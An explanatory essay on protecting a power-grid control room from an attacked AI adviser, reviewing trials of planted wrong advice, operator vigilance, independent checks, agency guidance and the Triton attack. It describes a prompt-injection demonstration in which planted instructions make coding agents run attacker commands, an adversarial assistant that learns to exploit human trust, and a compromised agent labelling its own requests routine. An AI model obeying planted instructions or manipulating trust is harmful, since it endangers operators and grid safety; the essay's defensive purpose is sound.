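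Training could prepare operators for an attack, but a general course on AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other. About 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

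The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have scored even lower. The course also taught general AI literacy, whereas an operator might need practice at recognizing a particular kind of false recommendation.

### Operators under simulated cyberattack

Most of these experiments concern an AI whose mistakes are not caused by an attacker. Working with the US Air Force, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017) studied operators whose equipment was under attack. Their paper, *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems*, noted that research had largely neglected how operators detect and respond to such attacks. Participants controlled an unmanned vehicle with help from an automated detector, called a Sentinel, that was supposed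 to raise an alert during an attack.

An alert prompted operators to look for more information, and they became suspicious if what they found seemed wrong. The alert alone didn't make them suspicious. More suspicious operators performed worse.

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance*, reported on 32 Air Force officers who each went through eight scenarios. Two kinds of scenario are particularly relevant, because the Sentinel was wrong in both:

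| Scenario | What the officers did |
|---|---|
| Attack, but no alert | 21.9% of responses relied too much on the system, and another 17.2% were less desirable for other reasons |
| Alert, but no attack | 95.3% of responses were highly desirable |

The officers were good at dismissing false alarms, so alerts did not make them reject sound equipment. They were worse at noticing an attack when the detector gave no alert. Many became suspicious in those cases and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. The percentages would fit 64 responses in each kind of scenario, or two per officer, so the 21.9 percent would be 14 responses.

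Suspicion again went with worse performance, but there are two reasons to doubt that this counts against distrust as a defense. The performance score included response speed, so officers who stopped to investigate lost points even if they made the right decision. The officers also became most suspicious during attacks, which were harder to handle than normal operation, so the difficulty could have caused both the suspicion and the poor performance. To separate the effect of suspicion from that of difficulty, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group of operators more suspicious and give everyone the same scenarios.

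In the master's thesis *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, which drew on interviews and an experiment, Alshammari (2019) recommends training air force operators to detect and respond to attacks on unmanned systems. This seems sensible, particularly since Gay and colleagues note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems. However, a recommendation is weaker evidence than a comparison of trained and untrained operators.

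Giving operators a specific check may be more useful than making them more suspicious in general. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, tested such a check with drones that might be receiving false location signals. Operators worked out by eye where the drone was, so they didn't have to rely on the signal. The researchers concluded that the approach was viable. Operators settled into two main strategies, and neither was significantly better at detecting attacks. If that carries over, a utility could give its operators an independent source of information and let them decide some of how to use it.

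Neither set of experiments involved an AI that gives advice in words. An operator can check a drone's reported location against the view from its camera, but a forty-step switching plan may contain one wrong step and a convincing argument for it.

### Staying alert when attacks are rare

People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. An operator might see thousands of sound recommendations for every corrupted one, or work for years without seeing a corrupted one at all. Fan and colleagues argue in their position paper that users relax their checks after a run of accurate advice. Better models could make this worse, because errors become harder to detect as an AI's output becomes more convincing, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

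Jones and colleagues saw little of this relaxation, but their participants relied heavily on the adviser from the start and used it for less than half an hour. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether operators become less vigilant over time or were never vigilant to begin with.

A utility can respond by exposing operators to bad advice more often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the outputs that people review and measuring how many they catch. This keeps reviewers in practice and provides the catch rate used in the stakes rule. If operators caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, with a plausible range of about 46 to 72 percent. A training simulator would be safer than a live control room, where the utility would need a reliable way to stop a planted recommendation before anyone carried it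 out.

If the planted errors were easier to spot than a real attacker's, the figure would overstate the utility's protection. Operators might also learn to recognize the tests, or assume that any odd recommendation was a test and fail to report a real attack.

### The time that checks take

Suppose an operator receives 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and each check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, leaving two for all other work. Checking only the 20 that could do the most harm would take one hour. The stakes rule is one way to choose those 20, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly reserves human review for unusual, irreversible or high-impact actions.

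It also recommends limiting how many reviews one person handles. The organization would track how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the AI. If the load went over the limit, the organization would have to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. Without a limit, operators under pressure will probably keep clicking approve, and the records will still list a person as having reviewed every recommendation.

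Attackers can also target the operator's time. *DDoD* (2023) describes attacks meant to exhaust both the people and the computers in a human-AI team, so that the team can no longer make good decisions. The paper illustrates these attacks with possible scenarios in several fields. Checking every recommendation would make operators easier to exhaust, which is another reason to check only those that could do the most harm.

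### Attackers who want the AI distrusted

An attacker might want the operator to distrust the adviser. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 95 percent of the time and the operator 80 percent. If the operator stopped using the adviser, mistakes would rise from 5 in 100 to 20 in 100. An attacker who could cause this by making the adviser commit a few visible errors would keep benefiting after losing access to it.

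Lu, Li and colleagues studied attacks of this kind in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023). They asked 225 people to identify birds in 26 photographs with the help of an AI that was normally 96 percent accurate. The researchers altered 5 of the first 16 photographs to make the AI wrong. The AI identified all of the last 10, which were unaltered, correctly, so anyone who disagreed with it there was rejecting correct advice.

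People agreed with the AI more or less often afterward depending on how the researchers chose which photographs to alter. The effect was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2 percent of the variation between people. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much trust the attacks destroyed in total. The results do suggest that an attacker could damage trust more by choosing the errors carefully.

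Fan and colleagues see a benefit in the same reaction, because an attacker whose errors are too visible loses influence over the operator. This would give operators some protection without training, since they would lose trust on their own.

The evidence for this protection comes from a simulation with no human participants. A formula raises or lowers the simulated operator's trust according to how the AI has just performed, and when trust falls below a set level, the operator decides alone. The main version assumes that the operator is right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, so decisions improve when the operator abandons the AI. The researchers chose these figures as a cautious assumption and also tried others. If the AI were more accurate than the operator, the same loss of trust would limit the attack but also cause more ordinary mistakes.

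The mechanism also depends on people noticing errors, but Fan and colleagues' later experiment showed that misleading explanations can keep trust in wrong answers almost as high as trust in right ones. An attacker may also be able to manage trust while exploiting it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an adversarial AI assistant learned to predict how much its three human teammates trusted it, and used those predictions to harm the team's results in a trivia game.

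Operators can avoid much of the damage by responding to a visible error with more checks instead of abandoning the adviser. In the units used earlier, checking 100 recommendations costs 100, while ignoring all of them leads to 15 more mistakes. Even checking everything costs less than ignoring the adviser if the average mistake costs more than about 7 units and operators still follow the advice that passes.

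## Checks that do not depend on the operator's suspicion

Training, warnings and the stakes rule all work only if the operator doubts the adviser at the right moment. A utility can also set up its equipment and procedures so that bad advice does less damage even when the operator believes it. The substation device's rule against energizing grounded lines already works this way.

The table lists six such defenses and the part of the attacker's expected gain that each one lowers. Each can fail if it shares something important with the adviser.

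| Defense | What it lowers | What it must not share with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | Chance that someone acts on bad advice | Sensors, and the network that carries their readings |
| Fixed limits in the legacy controller | Chance that a harmful command goes through | Any means of changing the limits |
| Second adviser | Chance of compromise, since the attacker needs both | Data, documents, underlying model and vendor |
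| Approval by a second person | Chance that someone acts on bad advice | The screen and the argument that convinced the operator |
| Record of sources | Chance of compromise, and how long it lasts | Permission to write or edit the record |
| Practice at working without the AI | Harm | Displays, data and skills that only the adviser supplies |

The examples below start from the earlier value comparison, with the operator following 80 percent of bad advice. The adviser and the operator are then each worth 25 to an attacker. As before, the numbers are invented.

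### Measurements and fixed limits

Suppose the adviser recommends moving flow to the second line because it has spare capacity. Separate software checks a temperature sensor on that line and holds the recommendation back if the line is already hot. If the software holds back 60 percent of harmful recommendations, the chance that someone acts on one falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the adviser's value to the attacker drops from 25 to 1.

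Checking a reading against a second sensor works only if the two are separate. Sensors from different manufacturers may send their readings through the same network device, so an attacker who controls the device can falsify both. A figure on the operator's screen may also look like a measurement when software has calculated it from the load readings it is supposed to check. To find such links, an engineer has to trace each reading back to the physical thing it measures. CISA gives vibration, temperature and voltage readings as examples of alternative sources, but a voltage reading would not help if it reached the operator through the same compromised system.

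Fixed limits require no comparison or judgment. If the controller's limits block half of all harmful commands, the adviser's value to an attacker falls from 25 to 5. The operator's value also falls, from 25 to 10, because the limits apply even to a bribed operator or an intruder with a stolen login.

But the limits can only stop what an engineer has foreseen and written as a rule, and a harmful switching plan might not break a rule at any step. They can also be less independent of the adviser than they appear. The rule about grounded lines needs a list of the lines crews have grounded, and if that list comes from the same maintenance tickets the adviser reads, one false ticket could make both wrong. The limits would also lose their independence if the adviser proposed new settings for them and engineers loaded those settings without reading them. Such proposals may become more common, since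 CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell devices with AI that helps engineer and modify the controls.

### A second adviser

A utility could buy a second adviser and act only when the two agree. If the two are independent, the attacker has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of compromising both. An attacker who tries the second only after compromising the first spends 22.5 on average. The expected gain is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 − 22.5 = −2.5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

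But if both advisers read the same false data, the attacker needs only one compromise, at the old cost of 15. Agreement between the advisers might also reassure the operator. If it raised the share of bad advice that the operator follows from 80 to 95 percent, the attacker's expected gain would be 32.5, higher than with one adviser. Partial independence helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can target whatever the two advisers share.

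A utility may not know which underlying model an AI product uses. Thapa and colleagues warn that products from different vendors can share the same one. This overlap is hard to find because tools for listing the components of an AI system are still immature. Their concern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 226 sources they retained for their August 2026 review, only 23 dealt with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defense.

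Using independent advisers also takes time, because someone has to resolve their disagreements. If each adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on nearly 10 percent of recommendations. In a shift with 200 recommendations, that is 19 disagreements, which would take about an hour to resolve at three minutes each. A pair of advisers that almost never disagreed would take less time, but the utility would have reason to doubt that they were independent.

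### A second person for irreversible acts

A utility could require a second person to approve the few actions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. Energizing a line is one example, because the harm can't be undone if a crew is working on it. Transferring flow to another line would not need a second approval, because an operator can usually undo it.

Suppose the second person approves only 30 percent of the harmful actions that the operator has already accepted. The adviser's value falls from 25 to −3, and the operator's from 25 to 4. If the second person only reads the same recommendation on the same screen, the approval rate might be 90 percent, and the adviser would still be worth 21. The second person would do better to check the state of the line first, perhaps by phoning the crew, and read the adviser's argument afterward. The two approvals should also come from separate computers,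 since an intruder who controls a shared one might be able to give both.

The same problem arises when software approves actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, recommends that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. It also warns that a single compromised agent can spread false information and exploit the others' trust. The agencies want system designers or operators, never the AI, to decide when a human must approve an action. Otherwise a compromised agent could classify its own request as routine.

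### A record of where each recommendation came from

If an engineer discovers that someone altered a switching procedure three weeks ago, a utility with good records can find every recommendation that used the altered version and restore the last sound copy.

In the FlipIt model, such a record makes resets easier and more reliable. If the record let the utility reset the adviser weekly instead of monthly, a successful break-in would last about three and a half days on average, down from about fifteen.

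The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and preventing agents from writing to the logs. The second precaution is essential because an attacker who controls the agent would otherwise control the record of its sources too. Such a record could be persuasive, since some physicians gave up right answers when a wrong one came with a citation.

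Thapa and colleagues point out that even an accurate record can show only where a component came from and whether anyone changed it, not that the component behaves safely. An intruder who edits a procedure with an authorized engineer's login leaves a record that looks proper.

### Practice at working without the AI

An attack does less harm if operators can keep the grid running without the adviser, because the utility can then disconnect a suspect adviser before it has proof. If this cut the harm from 100 to 50, the adviser's value to an attacker would fall from 25 to 5. Being able to run without the adviser would also remove much of what attackers gain by making operators distrust the AI.

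The fallback has to include equipment that doesn't depend on the AI adviser and staff who can work without it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The adviser's summary may also replace the displays they used to read.

The best available figures are for a harder test, running a plant without its central control system. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by SANS, a cybersecurity training company. Only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34 percent said they could partly do this, and 40 percent didn't know. In a smaller survey of security executives, every respondent expected their plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its office computers, and 62 percent expected to rely temporarily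 on manual controls.

The executives may be wrong because the people who would do the manual work often miss the rehearsals. Enterprise IT security staff are required at 83 percent of the exercises, but plant managers, engineers and operators at only 58 percent. Both surveys record opinions rather than test results. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored the practitioner survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. These sponsors have a reason to welcome alarming results, though it is less clear how their involvement would lead 40 percent of respondents to say they didn't know.

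Working without an AI adviser should be much easier than working without central control, at least for now. A utility could test this by switching the adviser off for a few shifts a year.

### Official guidance

The most relevant guidance for a control room is the document that CISA and eight partner agencies published on December 3, 2025. It is voluntary. Besides the advice on sensors and training, the agencies ask utilities to:

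- send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a lasting connection back in
- log the AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over
- require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and keep control over switching AI features off
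- add attacks on the AI, and failures of the AI, to their incident plans

The one-way connection is probably the most valuable item for the fictional control room. It would stop an attacker from using the adviser to reach the breakers, though a corrupted adviser could still give bad advice. The agencies let each utility set its own thresholds, and a threshold based on average accuracy could miss a selective attacker.

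The 2026 document on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, supplements this guidance. It covers ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December text for industrial ones. Its main advice is stricter. Organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more freedom and access.

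These documents collect expert advice and don't measure how much each control reduces successful attacks. A utility that followed all the advice would have good reason to feel better protected, but it would have no figure to use in the value comparison.

### The case against using agents at all

The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, thinks limits of this kind are not enough. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, demonstrated an attack on agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asks the agent to check unfamiliar code for security problems, instructions planted in the material make it run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent the attack.

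AI Now argues that developers cannot stop language models from confusing instructions with data, because the flaw lies in the models' design. Restricting what an agent may do reduces the exposure but leaves the flaw in place. Human approval does not remove the remaining risk, because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and tire of its requests. AI Now therefore advises against using agents in cyber defense, national security and critical infrastructure.

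It also advises against letting the output of any agent that reads untrusted data inform decisions critical to safety or security. Read broadly, this advice would rule out the fictional adviser, even though it can't operate a breaker.

Britain's NCSC accepts much the same premise about language models, yet it helped write guidance that allows agents for low-risk tasks. Neither side wants an agent freely operating a substation, but they disagree about whether to allow an AI that only recommends a consequential action. CISA and its partners would allow it, provided that a language model doesn't make the safety decisions.

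Thapa and colleagues make the fullest case for limiting how AI is used, which they call *bounded deployment*. The AI gets read-only access or narrow permissions, its advisory functions are kept separate from those that act, and people can reverse what it has done. They recommend this as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. These limits are meant to reduce the harm if the model is compromised.

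*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It presents several options with evidence for and against each, so the operator has to choose between them instead of accepting a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both overreliance and underreliance, but their paper proposes a framework and doesn't test the claim. An attacker who controlled such a tool could also slant the evidence. But AI Now's objection to language models may not apply to GridOptions, because it finds its options through mathematical optimization.

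The experiments on wrong advice support AI Now's view that human oversight is not enough. They don't settle whether utilities should do without AI, because fixed limits and independent measurements don't rely on oversight in the same way. AI Now's case is strongest for actions that no outside check can identify as harmful in time, such as an unusual switching plan that breaks no rule, and weaker for routine changes within firm limits. Operators may also make more mistakes without AI, and the institute's demonstration provides no way to weigh that risk.

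### Triton and attacks on the check itself

In 2017, attackers planted malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety controllers are separate from the equipment that runs a plant, and they shut the process down when they detect dangerous conditions, whatever the operators or the main controllers are doing.

The attackers already had access to the plant's network. If they wanted a later attack to proceed unchecked, they would gain most from corrupting the safety controllers. FireEye, which investigated the attack, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. The controllers compare the work of several internal processors, and they safely stopped the process when a comparison failed. Staff had taken a shutdown two months earlier for an equipment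 fault.

The safety controllers would have looked independent on a diagram because they were separate devices, but an attacker elsewhere on the plant's network could reach the computer that engineers used to program them. The controllers also had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

Triton involved no AI adviser, so it isn't evidence that deference attracts attackers. It does show that a capable group may spend months trying to get past a check. In the control room, such a group might target whoever can change the controller's limits, the second approver's login or the source of the reference measurements. Most would probably start with the login, since attackers tend to choose targets close to what they already know.

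An AI that protects the grid could also become a target. Thapa and colleagues describe how an adversary might exploit how it makes decisions so that its responses amplify a disturbance. Several protective systems reacting to one another could also amplify a disturbance. A simple rule that engineers can inspect may therefore be a better check on an AI than another AI.

### Reviewing the ranking after each change

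Each new defense changes which target is worth most, so a utility needs to repeat the comparison. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of taking over the legacy controller, at a cost of 10, and can then rewrite its limits. The controller is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10. The table adds three defenses one after another:

| Situation | Adviser | Operator | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defenses | 25 | 25 | 10 |
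| Limits block half of harmful commands | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A second person also rejects 70% of the rest | −9 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Changing the limits also requires a visit to the substation | −9 | −0.5 | −5 |

After the second defense, the controller is the best target, although its value hasn't changed. Spending more on the adviser at that point would not deter this attacker. The last row assumes that requiring a visit cuts the chance of taking over the controller to 0.05.

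The third row also assumes that the second person spots bad commands equally well whether or not they pass the limits. Those that pass probably look more ordinary. If the second person approved 80 percent of them, the adviser would be worth 1 and the operator 7. Multiplying the rates at which bad commands pass each check overstates the protection when the same commands tend to pass all of them.

A review after each change could go as follows:

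1. Add the new check to the list of targets, along with the people and computers that maintain it.
2. Trace what the check shares with the adviser and with the other checks.
3. Estimate each target's value again, with a low and a high figure for every uncertain number.
4. Test the whole chain in a simulator with planted bad recommendations, and count how many reach the simulated breaker.

Thapa and colleagues suggest that such tests also measure the time from the first unsafe behavior to its containment, including the minutes people spend interpreting an alert and getting approval to act. Even a check that catches every bad recommendation is of little use if the alert arrives after the breaker has moved.

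The utility should repeat the review when the vendor changes the model, when the adviser gains a new source of data, when experienced staff leave, or when the vendor gains customers. For example, if the adviser serves ten sites that all have the three defenses in the table, a single compromise is worth 45 to the attacker, and the adviser is the best target again. No single utility can prevent that, but the expected harm at its own site from an attempt on the adviser has still fallen from 40 to 6.
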